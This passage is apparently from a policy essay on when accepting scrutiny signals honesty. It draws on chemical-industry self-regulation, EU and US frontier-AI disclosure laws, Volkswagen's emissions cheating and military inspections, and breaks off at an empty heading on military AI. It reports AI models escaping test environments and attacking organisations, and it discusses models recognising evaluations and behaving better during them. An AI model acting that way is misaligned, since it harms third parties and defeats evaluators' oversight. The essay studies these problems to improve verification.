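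The code seems to have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. A different method put the figure at only 0.66 per 100 plants, but both estimates favor the code. Members may have followed the safety advice out of self-interest, since an accident damages the company's own plant, whereas neighbors bear much of the harm from routine pollution.

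### Auditors who checked the management system

The trade association announced major changes in 2002. That October, the industry responded to Lenox's criticism by pointing to a modernized management system and a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Outside certification of members' management systems began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

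Two studies covering 1996 to 2010 tested whether compulsory audits reduced members' emissions and accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies before and after audits became compulsory, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions in a sample of 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results can't rule out a small benefit, but the audits evidently didn't greatly improve members' performance.

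One likely reason is that the auditors examined management systems. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, reports that certification showed a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but didn't require any particular level of emissions. Legal requirements had also grown to cover 75% of the code's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Audits of management systems can sometimes help, though. The draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for such systems, in which certified facilities reduced pollution more than uncertified ones.

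### Four reasons to accept scrutiny

The evidence from the two cases supports four reasons why a weak or dishonest performer might accept scrutiny, though not equally.

| Reason | Elections | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing is costly | Strong: outsiders treated refusal as a sign of fraud | Weak: about nine in ten companies stayed out |
| Accepting gives cover | Moderate: on one index, even condemned governments scored better than those without observers | Moderate: dirtier companies joined more often |
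| Checks are weak | Mixed: observers criticized about a third of elections but missed many polling stations | Strong: members graded themselves, and later auditors didn't set limits on emissions |
| A lenient examiner is available | Strong: leaders with flawed elections behind them more often had a mixture of observers | No direct evidence |

Bad performers can therefore pool with good ones for different reasons. Cheating governments accepted observers despite a fair chance of being caught, because refusing would have looked worse. Chemical companies could stay out of Responsible Care without attracting much suspicion, but a dirty company risked little by joining and gained some protection.

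King and Lenox call this protection a "smoke screen". Without a common code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders tell the careful ones from the careless. Adopting the same code makes them look alike. After an accident, a member can also cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. A dirty company is more likely to need that defense, so membership is worth more to it. In the small model, V is therefore higher for the actors that observers want to screen out.

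### What made acceptance informative again

In the invented election example, 48 honest governments and 40 cheats invited observers, so outsiders could be only 55% sure that a government that invited them was honest. If the observers catch 28 of the cheats and publish their findings, 48 of the 60 governments with clean reports are honest, and outsiders can be 80% sure that a government with a clean report is honest. Observers can also cancel or withdraw a mission, which Hyde considers their strongest possible criticism. They rarely do this, but when they do, the government loses the benefit of having invited them.

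Federal emissions data did more to expose weak members of the chemical industry's program than anything in its safety code. The association didn't control the data, which covered members and non-members alike. The data also showed whether a company's pollution had fallen, whereas a self-assessment could at most show whether it had adopted the required practices.

Expulsion could have helped too, if companies had believed the threat. Self-regulation was stronger in the American nuclear power industry, whose association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of punishment may not explain all of its success. They conclude that codes may need penalties imposed by "informed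 outsiders". In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King also lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of effective programs.

### A handful of AI companies

These statistics are a poor guide to frontier AI. King and Lenox could compare 130 members with well over a thousand other companies, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. If all of them accept the same scrutiny, there is no comparison group. AI also has no agreed measure of harm comparable to pounds of toxic emissions. The statistics therefore don't show that about a third of the AI companies that accept audits are dishonest, or that joining a safety program makes a company 16% more dangerous.

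The change in what refusal means is more likely to carry over to AI, because it depends on expectations rather than on a large number of participants. Six companies have accepted the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor, so a seventh that refused would stand out even if it had good reasons. But there are few enough companies that outsiders can ask each one that refuses which terms it objected to.

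Like Responsible Care, the accord also calls mainly for teams, committees and procedures. The chemical industry's experience suggests that these may change little if auditors check only that they exist. A company that picks its own auditors could also hire a strict one and a lenient one and then quote the lenient one, as some governments do with election observers. Committing before the work starts to publish every audit it commissions would stop the company from hiding the strict verdict, but the experiment in Turkey suggests that the lenient verdict would still weaken the strict one's effect.

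If a law required every developer to report the same facts, disclosing them would no longer signal benign intent, because developers would have no choice. But the law could provide evidence about companies that would never have volunteered it, as the federal emissions data did for the chemical industry.

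## When the law requires disclosure: the European Union, California and New York

Laws now require some disclosures that AI companies used to make voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in effect since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws require frontier developers to document how they handle the most severe risks and to report serious incidents. Only the European rules also call for outside testing, which companies can sometimes avoid.

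### What the European Union asks for

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation includes the number of operations used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times the total for GPT-3. The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

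The AI Office can therefore obtain compute figures that most leading developers keep from the public. But these figures describe individual models on the European market, without the company-wide breakdown that could expose a project the developer never mentioned.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that fills in the details. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used another method.

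Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company should give the AI Office a full report on any model with systemic risk by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security laws require. The report includes all relevant test results and, for each of those tests, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so the company can't pick only its best examples. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

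The public sees much less of the report than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Outside observers therefore have to trust the AI Office to read the full version carefully.

### Outside evaluation and its two exceptions

The Code calls for signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model with systemic risk. "Independent" means the evaluators don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. They should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations, about the length of the shallowest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

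A company may skip outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The company makes this judgment itself but must justify it to the AI Office. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the reference even if no outsider evaluated it. This exception is unlikely to cover a leading company's new flagship model, which will normally outscore its predecessors.

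The second exception is for companies that search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, since a company could offer terms that few good evaluators would accept and then report that none had come forward. The AI Office would have to read the terms to detect this.

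### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

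Under California's SB 53, a large developer that releases a frontier model must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it need not use any. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to "trust but verify" and named third-party evaluation as a key instrument, but SB 53 requires little such verification. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

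SB 53 does cover models that the public never sees. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of using frontier models internally, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are confidential, but the state could still learn of a dangerous internal project from them, unless the company leaves it out.

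Leaving it out would be riskier than it used to be, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities or their superiors. An engineer who maintains the chips might know about a secret training run but fall outside this group. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting that the company had broken SB 53.

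New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies most of California's definitions and publication duties but has no whistleblower chapter. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Large developers must register with the office and pay for it. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded company must name only those who own 50% or more.

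| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with two exceptions | Developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
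| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The fines differ far more than the duties. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion in the EU. California's maximum for one violation is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026. In the small model, a fine of that size adds almost nothing to L, the loss from exposure. Most of the loss would have to come from bad publicity and its consequences, but incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public records laws. California will publish only anonymized totals from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028.

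The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### The first test in Brussels

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the European rules. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, impose fines, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order a developer to reduce a risk. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information.

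It had two incidents to investigate almost immediately. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Answers to these requests are better evidence than the voluntary documents, even when a company would rather not give them, because the AI Office chose the questions,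 while the companies presumably chose what to volunteer.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue the exemption covers these incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has the least power over unreleased models, where a company with hidden aims would most want to hide something.

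The European and American definitions of a reportable incident also differ, so the same escape could be reportable under the Code but not under SB 53. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Under SB 53, a hacking incident that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage seems to count only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

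The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that 34 of its 145 staff worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should focus on the few developers of the most capable models and that its first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

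### Bills before Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law in early December 2026. The news site Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would establish evaluations without setting binding federal safety standards.
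- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.

A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI outright and pause advanced development.

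The SAFE AI Act would probably raise the detection probability p the most, because evaluators working inside a company can notice projects that it doesn't submit for testing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended in 2026 that Congress begin by requiring transparency about how companies manage the risks of using AI to automate AI research, along with incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

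### What compulsion does to the signal

When a law requires every company to accept inspection, acceptance no longer changes what observers believe, a result called pooling. The inspection's findings are still informative. Suppose half of all AI companies have hidden aims, and inspectors catch 40% of these and never accuse a benign company. A clean result then raises the chance that a company is benign from 50% to 62.5%.

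A clean result can be more convincing under a voluntary scheme than under a mandatory one with the same inspectors. Suppose that 90 out of 100 benign companies would volunteer, and 30 out of 100 companies with hidden aims.

| | Voluntary | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Companies inspected | 120 | 200 |
| Companies with hidden aims exposed | 12 | 40 |
| Chance that a company with a clean result is benign | 83% | 62.5% |
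| Companies with hidden aims that avoid inspection | 70 | 0 |

Under the voluntary scheme, observers also learn from refusals, since 70 of the 80 companies that refuse have hidden aims. A customer looking for a trustworthy supplier would be better off with that scheme. But people who never chose to deal with the company gain little from knowing that it is probably hiding something, because the company can carry on anyway. For them, the 28 additional exposures matter more.

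The voluntary scheme also has this advantage only while refusing is easy. Once refusal becomes as damaging as it was for governments that turned away election observers, almost everyone volunteers and the two columns look alike, so requiring disclosure by law loses very little information.

Compulsory inspection can also change what companies do. With p at 0.4 and L at 30, a hidden aim brings an expected loss of 12, so a company that can't avoid inspection will drop any plan worth less than that. Under a voluntary scheme, it could refuse inspection. This benefit doesn't appear in the table, and it disappears if L is small.

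### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County allows a rare comparison between compulsory and voluntary disclosure. In January 1998 the county began giving restaurants a card with a hygiene grade based on an inspector's score out of 100. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, while others let the owner decide. Inspectors visited restaurants in both kinds of city, so the rules differed only in whether customers were sure to see the grade.

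In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) studied the change. Inspection scores rose whether or not posting was compulsory, but they rose more where it was. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, and concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

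The improvement under voluntary posting fits the theory of unraveling, in which observers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Diners should have found this inference easier to make than people judging AI companies do. Every restaurant had a recent grade and could post it for free, and a missing card was easy to notice when the restaurant next door displayed one. Even so, compulsory posting was associated with a larger rise in scores than voluntary posting.

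Later research did not support the health result. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so hospital admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method also found similar apparent effects in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading.

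The higher scores may also overstate how much cleaner the kitchens became. After the cards appeared, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90 or just above, which suggests that some inspectors were rounding up to an A. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that disclosure changes what customers and restaurants pay attention to than that it made anyone safer. An AI law could similarly produce better-looking risk reports without making AI safer.

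### How Volkswagen passed a compulsory test

Every car maker has to pass an emissions test to sell cars in the United States, so taking the test did not show that Volkswagen had good intentions. For years, passing it didn't either, because Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test. The official test puts a car on rollers in a laboratory and runs it through a published sequence of speeds. The software recognized these conditions from clues such as the speed, the running time and how little the steering wheel moved, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

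The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, and researchers at West Virginia University exposed the fraud by accident. The council wanted to know how much diesel cars sold in the United States polluted in everyday driving, since American emissions limits were stricter than European ones. It hired the researchers, who put portable instruments in three ordinary cars in 2013 and drove them on roads in California and beyond. Two were Volkswagens, one of which exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when the researchers tested them in a California laboratory.

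After the team published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled nearly 500,000 American cars that December to update their software. The California Air Resources Board tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after American regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

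The official test measured emissions accurately, but Volkswagen knew exactly what it would involve. Suppose a surprise inspection catches 40% of cheats and a predictable one catches 5%. A clean result from the predictable inspection would raise a 50% belief in the actor's honesty only to 51%. The West Virginia team restored the chance of catching a cheat, p, by measuring the same cars in conditions the software did not recognize as a test. Regulators could then impose a loss, L, by keeping new cars off the market.

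Miles Brundage discusses making AI safety evaluations resistant to deception as the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*). The problem is harder with AI in one respect, because a model may learn to recognize tests and behave better during them without anyone at the company intending it, whereas somebody at Volkswagen had to write the cheating software. A gap between test and ordinary behavior is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith by an AI company than it was for Volkswagen, but it is just as good a reason to distrust the test.

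The European Code partly protects against both kinds of cheating. Under the European Commission's text, signatories must use testing methods that minimize the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. They also may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on the questions. The closest equivalent to testing a car on the road is comparing a model's test results with records of its behavior in ordinary use. Outsiders can do part of this with released models, but only the developer has these records for internal models.

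### Choices that the law leaves open

Companies can still choose whether to sign the European Code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations.

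Neither decision is strong evidence of intent. The AI Act binds Meta and xAI whether or not they sign the Code, so a company with hidden aims can't escape its obligations by staying out. A signatory gets easier paperwork in return for promises that largely restate the law. The Code is more specific than the Act on outside evaluators and unredacted reports, so a company's response to those terms is more informative. xAI accepted the chapter containing them. Meta did not, but an observer could still ask whether it gives outside evaluators equivalent access, in which case its refusal to sign would hardly matter.

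Going beyond the legal minimum is a better signal of benign intent than meeting it. In California and New York, every large developer will have to disclose how far outsiders evaluated its frontier models, even if they weren't involved at all. A company that gives evaluators several months, lets them choose which models to examine and publishes their findings will stand out from one that does only what the law requires. The law makes companies easier to compare because they all have to answer the same question. If lawmakers later raise the minimum, companies will have to do more to stand out.

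Companies also choose which laws to support. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic said that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Asking for a law that would expose the company's own misconduct looks like a strong signal of benign intent, since the company can't later cancel the inspection.

The usual reply is that established companies like rules that burden their rivals. Economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs more. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by exempting companies below a revenue threshold from most of its duties. But according to the bill, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that already had one could support the law at little cost and make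 less open competitors catch up.

Whether this motive spoils the signal depends on how well the law detects hidden aims. Suppose complying with a proposed law would cost a large company 2, the burden on its rivals would be worth 5 to it, and exposure would again cost it 30. A benign company gains 3 and supports the law, perhaps for purely selfish reasons. A company with hidden aims supports it only if p, the chance of exposure, is below 0.1, because only then is the gain of 3 more than the expected loss of 30p. If the law brings in inspectors who have a 0.3 chance of detecting hidden aims, support is still good evidence of benign intent, even from a company that also hopes to hurt its rivals. If the law mainly requires documents that the company writes itself, p may well be below 0.1, and both types will support it.

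A company with hidden aims may campaign for a weak law to prevent a strong one. A company that expects to have no effect on whether a bill passes can endorse the bill just for the publicity. Support is most informative about a company's intent when the company can influence the outcome and the bill would let inspectors see something the company could otherwise keep hidden.

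## Military confidence-building measures, from troop notifications to AI

California can make an AI company publish its safety framework, but no government can make a rival disclose where it is massing tanks, so governments that want this information have to bargain for it. European states, the United States and Canada have done so since 1975 through confidence-building measures for their armies. Negotiators particularly feared that an army might gather for an exercise and then attack.

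### From Helsinki to Open Skies

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The notice period was a compromise. One proposal was for 60 days, and the Soviet side apparently responded by suggesting five, according to a cable declassified by the US Department of State (2014). Inviting observers was optional, and the Soviet Union had to announce only exercises within 250 kilometers of its European borders. NATO members had announced seven exercises by January 1976 (Hansard, 1976). In an article for the OSCE, Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, counts 72 large exercises that states announced between 1975 and 1986. Foreign observers attended 47 of them, under tight restrictions.

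The Stockholm Document of September 1986 covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals. It was also the first East-West agreement to provide for on-site inspection, according to the Helsinki Commission's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence and Security Building Measures* (2016), the record of a US hearing held days after the agreement. The Soviet Union did not agree to inspection until that summer.

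The US Department of State's text of the *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* describes how an inspection works. A state that doubts another's compliance names an area and gives its reasons. The host must reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then have 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground or the air, using their own cameras and binoculars. The host can keep them out of sensitive sites, but it can't refuse the inspection or delay it by disputing the reasons.

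The Vienna Document replaced these rules in 1990, and its members last revised it in 2011. The troop and tank thresholds below come from the Stockholm text and the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), which also lists thresholds for artillery and armored vehicles.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
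| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Exercises to open to observers | None; invitations are voluntary | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept each year | None | Up to 3 | Up to 3, plus 1 to 15 visits to check its data |

The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's whole territory at 72 hours' notice. President Eisenhower had proposed something similar in 1955, but Moscow rejected it as spying. Under the treaty, the United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus jointly, while Portugal had to accept two. The host received a copy of all the data and could check beforehand that the cameras were no sharper than the treaty allowed. Members flew more than 1,500 missions between 2002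 and 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021).

### Why an attacker has more to lose

A peaceful army that announces an exercise six weeks ahead loses some flexibility and lets rivals study its training. An army that plans to attack under cover of the exercise also loses surprise, because the defender has time to prepare. Observers may also notice field hospitals or stocks of live ammunition that an exercise doesn't need. If the attacker announces nothing, it risks an inspection wherever satellites show suspicious activity. Overflights make hiding harder still, because an army can't conceal several divisions on 72 hours' notice.

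The rules also make concealment more alarming. Suppose there are 40 peaceful exercises and one disguised attack. With no rules, a large gathering of troops has a 1 in 41 chance of being the attack. If the rules lead peaceful armies to open 38 of their 40 exercises to observers and the attacker lets nobody in, a closed gathering has a 1 in 3 chance of being the attack.

The Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna commitments are political and not legally binding, so a state can accept them when tensions are low and break them when it is ready to attack. Other states learn less from the signature than from whether the signatory still complies when they ask about a particular place and time.

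### Exercises just below the threshold

Russia and Belarus hold a large exercise called Zapad ("West") every four years. In 2017 they declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required a full observation mission, according to The Strategist's *Zapad 2017*. In *Formations and Units involved in 'Zapad-2017'*, the British think tank RUSI counted units from open sources and arrived at about 48,000 troops. Around 23,000 of them were in the areas set aside for the exercise, nearly double the declared figure. Some Western leaders had predicted 100,000 troops, about twice RUSI's total.

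Belarus did invite about 90 foreign officials to see parts of the exercise. In the Helsinki Commission's *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017), one of them, an American congressional adviser, described a briefing and a live-fire demonstration. The adviser found the visit valuable but had little chance to check how large the exercise was. The scrutiny was partial, and Belarus chose the day, the place and the guests.

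Russia can also split one big exercise into several that each stay under 13,000 troops, and NATO members have long complained that it does. It can instead call a snap exercise, because under the Stockholm rules an exercise that surprises the troops themselves needs no advance notice and requires observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. A 2010 OSCE article reports that states tended to use up the quota of three inspections early in the year, leaving none for later, and that the deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were too small to require observers.

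No attack followed Zapad 2017. Russia seems to keep observers out whether or not it is planning anything, which makes each evasion less informative. If peaceful armies in the example close 20 of their 40 exercises, the chance that a closed gathering is the attack falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 21.

In 2025 Belarus halved its part of the Zapad exercise, which removed its duty to invite observers, but it still invited every Vienna Document state, including Ukraine. Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) connects this to President Alexander Lukashenko's wider effort to look conciliatory to the West. *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* (Liang 2025) reports that days before the exercise, Lukashenko had agreed to free 52 prisoners in return for lighter sanctions on the national airline. Belarus therefore had a good deal to gain from openness and little to lose, because only about 8,000 troops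 were exercising there.

Official numbers remained unreliable. Russia kept its declared figure below the threshold, as RUSI notes, but President Putin then said that 100,000 had taken part. Lithuania's State Security Department put the total at up to 30,000 and thought Putin had probably exaggerated to deter rivals. A government may understate its forces to avoid observers and overstate them to frighten neighbors, sometimes for the same exercise.

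### How Open Skies lost its two largest members

The United States left the Open Skies treaty in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions. Russia had capped flights over its exclave of Kaliningrad at 500 kilometers and kept aircraft at least 10 kilometers from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*. Russia denied violating the treaty.

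Russia then asked the remaining members for a legally binding promise not to pass their data to the United States. Sixteen European members rejected its ultimatum but offered to keep talking. As Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia had by then stopped its own flights and introduced quarantine rules that made foreign ones impractical. Its withdrawal took effect on December 18, 2021, less than ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

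The withdrawal was weak evidence of a planned invasion, despite its suspicious timing. Russia had a plausible grievance, since it could no longer fly over the United States, its main rival, which might still have seen the pictures taken over Russia. Russia also said it would reconsider if the United States rejoined, but the Biden administration declined to do so in May 2021.

### Before the invasion of Ukraine

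Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. It skipped a meeting that Ukraine had requested under the Vienna Document, but in May it let Swiss inspectors into two border regions. Davis notes in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* that the inspectors' report remains restricted to OSCE governments. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether Putin had already decided to invade. If he had, Russia accepted the inspection while planning to invade, when refusing would have caused controversy and it had already pulled some troops back.

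Russia behaved differently once the attack was close. In January 2022 it declined an inspection that Latvia had requested, reportedly citing Covid-19. On February 11 Ukraine asked Russia to explain the troops around Ukraine, which Russia was supposed to do within 48 hours. Russia didn't answer, and it stayed away from the meetings on February 15 and 18. Belarus told the Baltic states that its joint exercise with Russia was under the reporting threshold. On February 14 it agreed with Ukraine on observation visits to each other's exercises. Ten days later, Russian troops invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

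Suppose an observer in January put the chance of an invasion at 30%. A state planning to invade might decline an inspection 80% of the time, and a peaceful state 30% of the time, since many countries had stopped hosting inspectors during the pandemic. Russia's refusal should then raise the observer's estimate to 53%. If 80% of states planning to invade and 20% of peaceful states would also ignore a request for an explanation, Russia's silence should raise the estimate to 82%. The Belarusian offer should have barely lowered it, because Belarus could make the offer without delaying anything Russia planned.

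Davis concludes that the Vienna Document helped draw attention to the build-up but could neither reverse it nor prevent the attack. Russia had about 190,000 troops around Ukraine by mid-February, which were visible by satellite anyway, and it was evidently willing to accept the harm from being exposed. After the attack, Russia said it would not supply even its routine force data for 2023, blaming Czech and Ukrainian decisions to stop exchanging data with it, Mamul.am reported.

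### Measuring each other's bombs

Underground nuclear tests are harder to check than troop movements because they are hidden from view. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union first had to work out how to check each other's tests without giving away secrets. A treaty they had signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but the two sides disagreed on how to measure a test's yield.

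Soviet negotiators preferred to rely on seismometers. These work at a distance, but their readings depend on the rock. An explosion of the same size registers roughly a third of a magnitude unit higher from the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, than from the American site in Nevada. Magnitude rises by about 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, so anyone who applied the Nevada formula to a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would have estimated nearly 400 kilotons.

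American negotiators wanted to bury a cable next to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it expands, and instruments on the surface time how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. This method is more direct, but it brings foreign equipment within meters of a nuclear weapon, where it might pick up electrical signals that reveal the weapon's design.

The two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Each side also gave the other data on five earlier tests. The teams spent months agreeing on drilling, cables and access, and learned which readings the host could safely share. New rules in 1990 allowed cable measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons and let the host fit devices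 that blocked the sensitive signals.

Each host in the experiment chose which bomb to explode, which limited what the explosion itself could reveal about Soviet honesty. But measuring an explosion at Semipalatinsk also showed how to interpret seismic records from that site, including records of past tests that the Soviet Union could no longer alter. A state that had been cheating for years would have had good reason to refuse. The experiment was therefore a better signal than an ordinary visit to a site of the host's choosing, although it also served a practical purpose, since both states wanted the treaty to work.

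### Proposals for military AI

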